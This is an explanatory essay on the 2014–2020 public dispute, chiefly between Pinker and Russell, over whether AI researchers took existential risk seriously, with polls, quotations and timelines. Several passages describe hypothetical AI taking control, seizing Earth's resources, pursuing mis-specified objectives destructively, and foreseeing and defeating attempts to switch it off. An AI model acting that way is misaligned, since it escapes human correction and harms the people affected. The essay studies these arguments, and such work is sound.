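# Did AI researchers take existential risk seriously? The dispute over expert opinion before 2023

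## What the dispute was about

Between 2014 and 2020, a small group of scientists and writers argued in public over what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believed about the dangers of AI. Steven Pinker wrote in 2018 that most AI experts were not losing sleep over the idea that AI might destroy or enslave humanity. Stuart Russell held that many of the best researchers took the danger seriously. Each side cited evidence, including quotations, lists of names and polls.

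Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the remark in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He is not an AI researcher, but in the late 1980s and the 1990s he took part in a long debate about the limits of neural networks, the technique behind most of the AI of the 2010s. He recalled that debate in the Future of Life Institute's recorded conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled senior researchers in 2016 on when superintelligence would arrive. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential threats who then published as Phil Torres, wrote to several of the people Pinker had quoted or cited to ask whether he had represented them fairly.

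### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) gives as the clearest example an asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. Scholars disagree about what else qualifies. A few count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. Under most definitions, the harm has to be permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered. A researcher who says she is worried about AI may therefore be thinking of lost jobs rather than an existential risk.

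Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, rather than one narrow task. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was narrow because it could do nothing else. Surveys of researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means AI at roughly human level, but each survey defines it differently. One survey often cited in 2014 defined it as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

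*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Russell's illustration was a general whose opponent uses such a machine to plan its campaign. The machine has already anticipated whatever the general tries, much as AlphaGo anticipated the moves of its human opponents. Some writers expect the step from human level to superintelligence to be short because, as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own successor, which could design the next.

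The value alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people want rather than a faulty statement of it. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. Stuart Russell described the mechanism in more mathematical terms in 2014, in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprinted as *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Nothing in the objective constrains the other variables, so if pushing one of them to an extreme improves the score even slightly, the system will often do so. For example, suppose a system runs a dam and its objective is the water level behind the wall. The objective doesn't include the flow down the valley, so if the quickest way to reach the right level is to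 open every gate at once, the system opens them and floods the town below.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book, Pinker gave an AI flooding a town as an example of a scenario too silly to fear. He and Russell had much the same problem in mind, but they disagreed about whether competent engineers would ever let it happen.

### Why expert opinion came to matter

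For most of the 2000s only a small circle of people worked on these questions. One of them, Bostrom, gathered the arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reached a much wider public. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was soon recommending it. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). In January 2015 Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people were not (The Fiscal Times 2015,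 *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines*).

None of the three was an AI researcher, and neither was Bostrom. Not all AI researchers agreed with them. The Week's *Bill Gates* pointed out that Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, had played down the danger days before Gates spoke. Newspaper readers who couldn't judge the technical arguments could still ask which of these people knew the subject.

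In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the topic since about 2007, described how the objection to it had changed. At first, people told him to come back when anyone other than internet cranks believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, the reply became that no real expert believed in it. Alexander quoted several articles of this kind, including one by the writer Ramez Naam, who said that, as far as he knew, none of the three had worked substantially with AI, and asked what actual AI researchers thought.

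The people who were worried had been appealing to the experts too. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation focused on the danger, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) for the World Economic Forum. He began with expert opinion, citing a survey, before making any argument about machines. He went on to doubt how much weight such surveys deserved, since people who build practical AI systems are not experts in long-range forecasting. By the middle of 2015, both camps were looking for support from the same few thousand experts.

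### Four claims

"AI researchers are worried" is too vague a statement to check, and so is its opposite. Depending on who is speaking, either may concern any of these claims:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It carries a real chance of existential catastrophe.
4. Work on that danger deserves priority now.

The dispute involved four questions: whether superhuman AI was possible, how near it was, how dangerous it would be, and how much priority the risk deserved. The parties often conflated these questions, sometimes within a sentence. In 2016 a panel of AI researchers, reporting for a long-term study called AI100, wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Few people in the field would have disputed that such machines were not near. But the claim that they were probably impossible astonished Russell, who wrote in *Many Experts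 Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that he could not recall serious AI researchers saying such a thing in public before. Pinker came close to the same denial when he called the concept of AGI "barely coherent". Anyone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible has little reason to consider the other three questions, at least where the feared catastrophe is a loss of control to superhuman machines.

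Timing caused the most confusion. Warnings about the danger generally didn't depend on advanced AI arriving soon, but sceptics tended to answer them by saying it was far off. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought a solution would itself take several decades. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell criticised Etzioni for inferring from researchers' distant dates that they saw no threat. In 2020 Russell told Pinker that most AI experts expected superintelligent AI around the middle of the century, while he was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the century's end.

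The danger claim is hard to pin down because "a real chance" could mean almost any number. Vold and Harris set out the usual argument premise by premise. Someone could build a machine with a decisive advantage over human intelligence. People might then be unable to control it. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so those goals might conflict with human values. Whatever its final goal, it would probably pursue intermediate goals that are bad for people, such as acquiring resources. They conclude that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. This is much weaker than saying that such a catastrophe is likely, or that it has a one in twenty chance, and a person can accept every premise without having a particular probability in mind.

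In the 2020 conversation, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by either tight restrictions or a technical solution. Someone who read only this forecast could take him for a sceptic, but he thought the good outcome depended on people discussing the possible failures beforehand, as nuclear engineers do with reactors.

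Priority depends on the size of the danger, how long the remedy would take, and what else the same people could be doing. Russell wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Etzioni told Inverse, a science and technology website, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over fifty or a hundred years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. Pinker doubted the danger itself, and thought that fear of it could do harm by turning the public against a useful technology, as he believed had happened with nuclear power, and by drawing clever people away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

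A researcher could answer yes to some of the four questions and no to others, as an invented case shows. In 2016 a Dr Keller works on machine translation. She thinks human-level AI is possible because the human brain is itself a physical object. She sees a 30 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2100, so she would not call it near. If it does arrive by then, she sees a 5 per cent chance that it will lead to an existential catastrophe before the century ends. Her overall figure for such a catastrophe this century is therefore 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent. She thinks nearly all AI safety money should, for now, go to systems already on the market or close to it, such as self-driving cars. Dr Keller therefore accepts possibility but rejects nearness and priority. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, but whether she accepts danger depends on whether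 5 per cent counts as a real chance.

A hypothetical researcher, Dr Keller, could be listed on either side of the dispute without being misquoted. If a journalist asked whether she lost sleep over killer robots, she would say no. A pollster who asked only when human-level AI would arrive would class her with those who thought it very far off. If another pollster asked how likely a catastrophe would be if human-level AI arrived, she would say 5 per cent. If a third asked about the chance of a catastrophe this century, without that condition, she would say 1.5 per cent. She would probably sign a letter supporting research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. If she came to believe that a solution needed fifty years of work, she might well accept that the work was a priority without changing her date or either probability.

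### The main exchanges, 2014 to 2020

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- November 2014: The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI*, responded on the website Edge.org to remarks by Musk and Hawking. Pinker and Russell both added comments. MIRI (2014) described the conversation as partly a discussion of Bostrom's book.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, published an open letter on AI research.
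- May 2015: Naam and Alexander published rival selections of AI researchers' views.
- 2016: Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).
- September 2016: Etzioni published his poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details.
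- November 2016: Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni, who responded on 2 November.
- February 2018: Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*.
- 2018: Torres posted *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* chapter on existential threats.
- 26 January 2019: Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, took the criticism to the readers of Salon.
- 29 January 2019: Pinker's reply appeared on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).
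- October 2019: Russell published *Human Compatible*, his book on the problem of controlling AI.
- 15 June 2020: The Future of Life Institute released its conversation between Pinker and Russell.

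## Pinker's case that most AI experts were not worried

### The sentence and its evidence

Pinker makes his claim about AI researchers in one sentence of *Enlightenment Now*. After naming Musk and Hawking as smart people who took the danger seriously, he wrote that the smart people "who aren't losing sleep" include "most experts in artificial intelligence" and most experts in human intelligence. The danger he meant was that AI would subjugate people, "intentionally or accidentally", which he called the Robopocalypse. Popular Science included the passage in its extract from the book.

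Some of the people most worried about AI also thought psychologists should have a say, which matters because a critic might suspect Pinker of padding the numbers by including experts in human intelligence, who are psychologists like him. In 2015 the website Edge.org published a large collection of short essays about machines that think, and MIRI picked out the 32 argumentative ones by computer scientists and software engineers. In a note in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, MIRI warns readers not to treat this group as uniquely qualified, since psychology and neuroscience are "highly relevant to this debate".

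Pinker put his evidence in an endnote, which he later described as "a list and the results of a survey". The list, as Torres quoted it, is of "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that high-level AI poses the threat of "an existential catastrophe". It included Stuart Russell, who told Torres that this misdescribed him. Such a list, however long, could show only that some qualified experts were sceptical. Showing that most were would require a count of the whole field, or at least a fair sample of it, so that part of Pinker's claim depended on the survey.

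Pinker also makes the claim in different strengths. The main text is about experts who aren't losing sleep, and the endnote is about experts who are publicly sceptical. By January 2019 he was writing that most AI researchers dismissed the threat, which is a stronger claim than saying they weren't losing sleep over it.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had talked to Pinker while he was writing *Enlightenment Now* and admired the result. In *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now* (2018), Aaronson described spending years among people who considered value alignment the most pressing problem facing humanity. He strongly disagreed with them, but only because he thought "more prosaic things are much more imminent threats". The threats that frightened him were climate change and a slide back into authoritarianism. He accepted that AI could be a threat, and he thought Pinker's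 arguments against the danger didn't hold up well.

### Why practitioners would be calm

Pinker thought people who build AI would be unafraid of it because they make it the way engineers make anything else: gradually, to satisfy several requirements at once, with tests before release and adjustments afterwards. He thought the feared scenarios required engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In his 2019 defence of the book, he added that no complex technology ever has just one goal, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

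He also thought practitioners knew how limited their systems were. A photo-captioning program of the time captioned an image of a plane about to crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac". A game-playing program could fail if the scoring rules changed slightly. Pinker's later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* listed the conditions he believed the technology still needed: well-defined inputs and outputs, enormous sets of training examples, an immediate and precise measure of success, an environment that doesn't change, and no need for step-by-step or abstract reasoning.

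These explanations support different conclusions. If engineers always test their systems and give them several goals, that is a reason to doubt that advanced AI will be dangerous, whenever it arrives. The narrowness of AI systems in 2018 was a reason to think advanced AI was far off, but only while systems remained narrow. Pinker did not separate the two arguments, and when he described how researchers felt, he reported only a complaint about timing. He wrote that many were annoyed by hype that had misled people into thinking AGI was "just around the corner".

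One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) expressed that annoyance, welcoming the field's revival but complaining that some people had become too optimistic. The contributor wrote that human-level AI was not close and that Hollywood had helped to fill the press with doomsday images. The piece also includes a joke from Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, that people used to lament AI's failure and now lamented its success.

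Aaronson, a computer scientist, had read Pinker's reasons for calm and did not share them. He pointed out that two of them conflict. Pinker held that intelligence is a set of tools separate from goals, so a clever machine need not seek power. He also held that a clever machine would understand what people meant, and so would not turn the universe into paper clips. But if intelligence and goals are separate, Aaronson asked, why couldn't a vast intelligence serve a goal that looks insane to us? Pinker also trusted engineers not to build something destructive, but Aaronson noted that people had built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed to them morally impeccable. One reviewer's objections can't show what most researchers thought, but they do show that a person could know the field's machines well and remain unpersuaded.

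Pinker's account of what the field was working on was less well supported. "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI," he wrote, because it would be commercially dubious and the concept was barely coherent. In a paper on misinformation about superintelligence, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, cited this remark as an example of a clearly false statement. Torres, who quoted Baum's paper in Salon, wrote that there were at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university.

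The mistake doesn't refute the claim about most experts. Forty-five projects might employ a small fraction of the world's AI researchers, and people who set out to build AGI may be unusual in other ways. But it makes Pinker a less reliable source on the field's opinions, since he didn't know that part of the field was pursuing something he thought barely coherent. Some of the best-known sceptics also had no difficulty with the concept of AGI.

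### The sceptics' own reasons

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the clearest case. In a September 2017 essay, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about AI and named Etzioni as an ally in pushing back against it. Yet he wrote that he had always worked in the field to build autonomous agents that operate much as living beings do. He thought AGI was of course possible in principle, or he would never have started, but that humans might not be clever enough to work out how to build it.

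Brooks most firmly rejected the predicted timing. In 2017 no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, so he saw no prospect of programs soon redesigning themselves. He also pointed to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had known its complete wiring, all 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, for about thirty years, but researchers trying to simulate the animal said they were not yet halfway there. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Brooks accepted the rule of thumb that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and thought it probably applied to AI.

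He rejected the danger as well. He granted that machines could have badly chosen objectives, and gave the example of buying an airline ticket and then seeing advertisements for the same flight on every web page. But he thought the paper-clip machine could never exist in the real world, because a program able to invent ways of subverting human society would also understand the trouble it was causing people. This is also Pinker's argument, made here by someone who had spent his career building robots. The roboticist called fears of an AI that comes to hate people "even wronger".

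Brooks suspected that researchers had found value alignment intellectually interesting and promoted it as urgent, and that hangers-on had then turned it into a threat to mankind. One proposal was to prove mathematically that a system's goals matched people's. He called this a vain hope, since large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, although horses are strong and have desires of their own.

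Of the four claims, Brooks accepted that human-level AI is possible and rejected the other three. His reasons for rejecting the danger are hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. He complained that people who fear AGI treat it as magic. Because nobody knows how to build it, he argued, its properties are "completely unknown", and its believers can credit it with any power they like. The complaint is fair, but if the properties are completely unknown, nobody can be sure that a powerful machine with a foolish goal will never exist.

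*ai risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, cites Brooks for a more modest argument, that the dangers would not be sudden and there would be time to change course. Someone who believes this can still accept that the danger is real. Russell also expected early warnings, but he still wanted the work to begin at once.

Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep-learning project and then became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their most famous line when he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the threat is too distant to be a priority. It still allows that such robots are possible and would be dangerous, since Mars could become overcrowded one day and that would be bad for the people living there. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, rejected the danger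 itself. Like Pinker, he argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist who worked on language, objected to the people giving the warnings. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom was warning about AI "without any detailed diagnosis" of the field's methods, goals and successes. Wilks added that Joseph Weizenbaum had also warned the public, about his own conversation program ELIZA, "but at least he built it first". This is a complaint about credentials, and all four claims could be true even if Bostrom knew nothing about computers. Weizenbaum's example also counts against the idea that building AI makes people calm about it. Pinker called him one of the gloomiest prophets of technology of all time. Pinker was in a class of graduate students whom Weizenbaum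 addressed in 1976, and remembered him urging them not to work on speech recognition because its only conceivable use was government surveillance.

Brooks and Ng both believed that human-level AI was a long way off. That was enough to keep them from worrying, which was all that Pinker's original sentence required. But by 2019 Pinker was describing most of the field as dismissing the existential threat, and the belief that human-level AI was distant wasn't enough to show that both men did so.

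### The comparison with climate science

Pinker's critics had brought up climate change first. In Salon, Torres reported that some scholars of AI risk had begun to speak of "AI denialism", by analogy with climate denialism. Torres also quoted Baum's remark that some observers had likened Pinker's scepticism to the politicised scepticism in debates about climate change. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who shared Torres's concern, told Torres that this denialism was very common, including among many "accomplished and brilliant public intellectuals".

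In the reply posted on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker used the comparison with climate change to support his own case. He wrote that climate change is real and that 97% of climate scientists accept it, whereas the existential threat from AI was "completely hypothetical, and dismissed by most AI researchers".

This is a good answer to the charge of "denialism", since a denier rejects something the relevant experts have established, and AI researchers had established nothing comparable about extinction. But Pinker also compared two figures for expert opinion that don't measure the same kind of thing.

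Pinker compared 97% agreement that climate change is real with disagreement about a worst case for AI, that it threatens human existence. The equivalent climate claim would be that warming will destroy civilisation, which Pinker himself kept separate from the scientific consensus. By Aaronson's account, the book follows mainstream climate science in almost every detail but cautions against telling people that climate change is plausibly the end of civilisation, because they will become fatalistic.

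To produce a proper 97 per cent figure for AI in 2018, somebody would have needed an exact statement for researchers to accept or reject, such as "the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century is below 1 per cent". The choice of number would affect the result, since Dr Keller, the invented researcher who estimated the chance at 1.5 per cent, would reject this statement but accept one that said 2 per cent. Pinker never said how low a researcher's estimate had to be to count as dismissing the threat. A researcher who had never thought about the threat wouldn't count as dismissing it, since they would have no opinion.

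They would also have had to decide who the experts were. Climate scientists study the climate, but most AI researchers don't study whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the few who do may have chosen the subject because it worried them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew these ideas least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may learn the arguments. Either way, the percentage would depend on how much someone had to know about the subject to count as an expert. The survey is also too recent to show what the field thought in 2018.

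Then enough of the experts would have to answer. If 300 out of 1,000 experts reply and 291 of them dismiss the threat, that is 97 per cent of the replies but only 29.1 per cent of the experts. To be certain that at least 970 of the 1,000 dismiss it, a pollster would need at least 970 replies, even if everyone who replied agreed. A voluntary poll is unlikely to get that many, so the pollster has to assume that the experts who didn't answer think much like those who did, and needs some evidence for that assumption.

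Pinker claimed only that "most" AI researchers dismissed the threat to human existence, which would be true if 51 per cent did. The field would then be about as divided as it could be, but a reader who saw "most" right after the 97 per cent figure for climate could easily think it was more united.

Pinker's description of the threat as "completely hypothetical" didn't help his case either. Climate scientists can check their views against a century of temperature records, but AI researchers in 2018 had no comparable record for a machine that nobody had built. The more hypothetical the threat was, the weaker their dismissal was as evidence against it.

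## Russell's case that leading researchers were worried

### Answering "we're the experts"

Russell's argument about experts needed only a few people of undoubted competence, whereas Pinker's claim needed a majority of the field. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gave three examples of people who attributed the worry to ignorance. Etzioni wrote in 2014 that every new technology since the mechanical loom had scared people, and that "our fearful minds fill in the details" when we don't know what is coming. In January 2015, Popular Science ran an article titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". In 2017 David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, assured the US Congress that people who applied machine intelligence in the real world could see that the technology did not support the fear-mongering. Russell paraphrased all three as "Don't listen to them; we're the experts."

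Russell thought the Popular Science article's own evidence undermined its argument. The article relied on interviews with four researchers, and by his account all four had told the interviewer that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. That is a fair correction, though a researcher can think an issue is important without being very worried about it.

Russell then wrote that Musk, Hawking and Gates, whom the experts were dismissing, certainly understood scientific and technological reasoning, and that it would be even less plausible to call Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky unqualified to discuss AI. When the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed an extract in October 2019, Russell instead grouped Gates with the four pioneers and added that all five had "raised concerns".

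### What the four pioneers said

Turing, a founder of computer science, spoke about the danger twice in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. On BBC radio he said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the prospect a "new danger" that could give us anxiety.

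Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950, and by 1960, on Russell's reading, he had found the central difficulty, which is that nobody can define human purposes correctly and completely. In *God and Golem* (1964) he wrote that badly chosen purposes had done little harm only because machines were too limited to carry them out fully. This is very nearly the value alignment problem as Russell states it. Pinker could hardly object to Wiener's credentials, since he called Wiener a "foundational contributor" to the theory that thinking is a form of computation.

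Good broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War. He opened his 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine" enthusiastically, claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He predicted that it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell complains that people usually leave out this condition. He adds that Good, who had put an enormous value on human-level AI, later wondered whether that value should have been negative.

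The evidence on Minsky is thinner. He helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. Russell quotes his 1967 forecast that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines, but that forecast is about timing, not danger. Russell and Norvig's textbook also credits him with a thought experiment in which a machine, told to solve a famous mathematics problem, takes over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers. This is a kind of warning, but it doesn't show how likely Minsky thought such an outcome was.

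Turing died in 1954, Wiener in 1964, Good in 2009 and Minsky in 2016, so none of the four could have answered a survey in 2018. Gates was alive, but he was not an AI researcher. The list is therefore no evidence of what the field believed when Pinker wrote. It is still a good answer to Etzioni and Kenny, because at least three founders of the subject had voiced the fear half a century before Musk did, and nobody could say that they didn't understand computers.

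### The living researchers

Russell could document his own worry better than that of any other living researcher. The first edition of his and Norvig's textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He said so in April 2014 in a Huffington Post article he wrote with three physicists, including Hawking.

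Russell acknowledged that the many people who had begun to consider by 2010 that superhuman AI might not be a good thing were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He would therefore have agreed with Pinker's sentence as a description of 2010. He thought things had changed since, and wrote that Scott Alexander's 2015 list of researchers who had raised the issue was "now much longer", but he didn't name the additions there.

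The endorsements at the front of the 2023 reissue of Russell's *Human Compatible* include two from eminent AI researchers. Judea Pearl, whose work on probability reshaped AI in the 1980s, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, wrote that it addressed "a fundamental challenge for humanity". These remarks are undated, and publishers collect them to sell books. Pearl's also counts slightly against Russell for the year in dispute, because if a book published in October 2019 converted him, he presumably did not share its concerns when *Enlightenment Now* came out in February 2018.

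In the Future of Life Institute's conversation of June 2020, Russell told Pinker that he had just been reading a letter from a very senior colleague, a former president of AAAI whom he did not name. "Five years ago, everyone thought Stuart was nuts, but Stuart was right," the colleague had written. The colleague added that people had to take these risks seriously, and that they all owed Russell a great debt for bringing the subject into the AI community.

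For Russell this was a vindication, and a former head of the field's main scientific society is a good witness. But the letter also supports Pinker. "Everyone" must be an exaggeration, but even allowing for that, a well-placed observer remembered 2015 as a time when most colleagues found Russell's worry eccentric. Pinker published his sentence about halfway between 2015 and the year of the conversation. Opinion had moved by 2020, at least in this one case, but the letter doesn't show how far it had moved by 2018.

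### Russell's account of his colleagues

Much of what Russell wrote about other AI researchers counts against the idea that most of them agreed with him. "Within the AI community, a kind of denialism is emerging," he wrote. He collected arguments that he thought people should regret making, and withheld their names because all of them were well-known AI researchers. One argument was that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that horses are far stronger than people and nobody worries about proving them safe. Russell replied that a horse's strength doesn't enable it to take over the world, but a machine's intelligence might.

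In the Spectrum extract, Russell said that he had met dozens of such arguments in articles and at conferences. He wrote that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers was "we can always just switch it off". He considered this hopeless, because a superintelligent machine would foresee the attempt and would fail at its task if anyone succeeded. But people who give that answer are not worried, and by Russell's own estimate it may have been the most common one.

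In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Alexander called *Human Compatible* proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was "worth writing books about". He also wrote that in the chapter on the debate, Russell surveys other top AI scientists, who say the subject isn't worth worrying about yet, and pronounces them "super wrong". Both descriptions are accurate, since Russell was a leading researcher worried about the danger and his book argued with many of his peers.

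To explain the sceptics' attitude, Russell wrote that a perceived threat to a person's lifelong vocation can lead someone intelligent and usually thoughtful to say foolish things, and that a field that feels under attack tends to unite in its own defence. If he was right, the number of sceptics is poor evidence that the danger is small, but it doesn't follow that there were few of them. If anything, he probably felt the need to explain their denial because he had met a lot of it.

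Russell also used a historical example to argue against trusting experts' dismissals. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist alive, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

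The story shows that the best expert in a field can be wrong about what the field will achieve. But Russell picked it knowing how it ended, and a fair test of expert dismissals would also count the ones that turned out correct. If the story is a reason to distrust eminent scientists, it is also some reason to distrust Turing and Wiener. Alexander, half joking, suggested getting round this with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. That rule favors Russell over the AI100 panel, whose members thought superhuman robots probably impossible, but not over Brooks, who had always granted that human-level AI was possible and disputed the rest.

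None of this refutes Pinker's original sentence. To show that most AI experts were losing sleep, Russell would have had to cite more than half of the field, but he could offer only himself, an anonymous letter-writer, two endorsements and a list whose new members he didn't name.

Russell has a better answer to Pinker's stronger claim, made in 2019, that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. He wrote that many sceptics, when pressed, would concede that the problem was real, though not close at hand. He quoted Alexander's joke that the sceptics think a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary work but nobody should panic, while the believers insist that nobody should panic but a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary work. A researcher who concedes this has not dismissed the threat. However, "many" is Russell's impression of colleagues he had been arguing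 with for years, and some of them may have conceded the point to end the conversation.

### Surveys, cited for dates

A survey could have supplied the count that Russell lacked. He cited surveys in *Human Compatible* to support a claim about timing, that most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. His endnote refers readers to AI Impacts and to Grace and colleagues' paper on their 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked how good or bad the results would be, but Russell did not use those answers in that passage.

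Russell compared the typical date with his own, which was later, at about eighty years. He had learned to be careful with such figures. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, under rules that forbade anyone to attribute remarks, he prefaced his answer with "Strictly off the record" and said that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminators. The headline described "sociopathic" robots overrunning the human race within a generation. Anyone who relied on newspapers for expert opinion that week would have thought Russell was predicting imminent catastrophe.

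Russell made the comparison again in 2020, telling Pinker that most AI experts expected superintelligent AI sooner than Russell himself did. According to the Future of Life Institute's transcript, he put the usual estimate at about twenty years among researchers in Asia, particularly in China, and perhaps forty in the United States and Europe. That would mean roughly 2040 and 2060. He said Bostrom's estimate was about the same as his own.

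In the book, the surveys are about human-level AI, but in the conversation most experts are said to hold the same opinion about superintelligent AI. Grace and colleagues' definition narrows the gap, since a machine that outperforms human workers at every task is already more capable than an average human. But such a machine need not be far better than the best humans in practically every field, and someone who expects it by 2060 may expect superintelligent AI much later, or never.

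The comparison was still useful to Russell because it showed that worrying about AI did not depend on expecting rapid progress. He was among the most worried people in his field, yet his forecasts were slower than most. In a note to the book he pointed out that Etzioni's analysis of his own 2016 poll had counted anyone who expected to wait more than twenty-five years as unconcerned, a group that would include Russell and Bostrom.

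### The failure mode and the forecast

Russell also admitted to Pinker that, as a forecaster, he did not find destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible. This looks more awkward for him, because it is reasonable to ask what the best-known worrier in the field was worried about.

Russell answered that he was doing what nuclear engineers do. In one type of reactor, molten sodium carries heat away from the core, and the turbine side contains water. An engineer looks at the drawings and asks what would happen if the sodium reached the water. The resulting explosion could rip off the containment, so the designers change the drawings. Russell thought AI researchers were all building to one flawed design, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thought somebody should point out how this could fail while companies and governments were investing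 hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

Someone can seriously warn of a disaster and still forecast that it is unlikely. To use invented numbers, suppose the engineer thinks the reactor, built as drawn, has a 20 per cent chance of exploding, and that there is only a 1 per cent chance her colleagues won't fix the fault once she has described it. Her forecast of an explosion is then 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one in 500, and she can honestly call an explosion implausible. If she says nothing and nobody else spots the fault, the chance is 20 per cent. Her forecast is low because she expects the warning to work, so it would be a mistake to cite the forecast as a reason not to give the warning.

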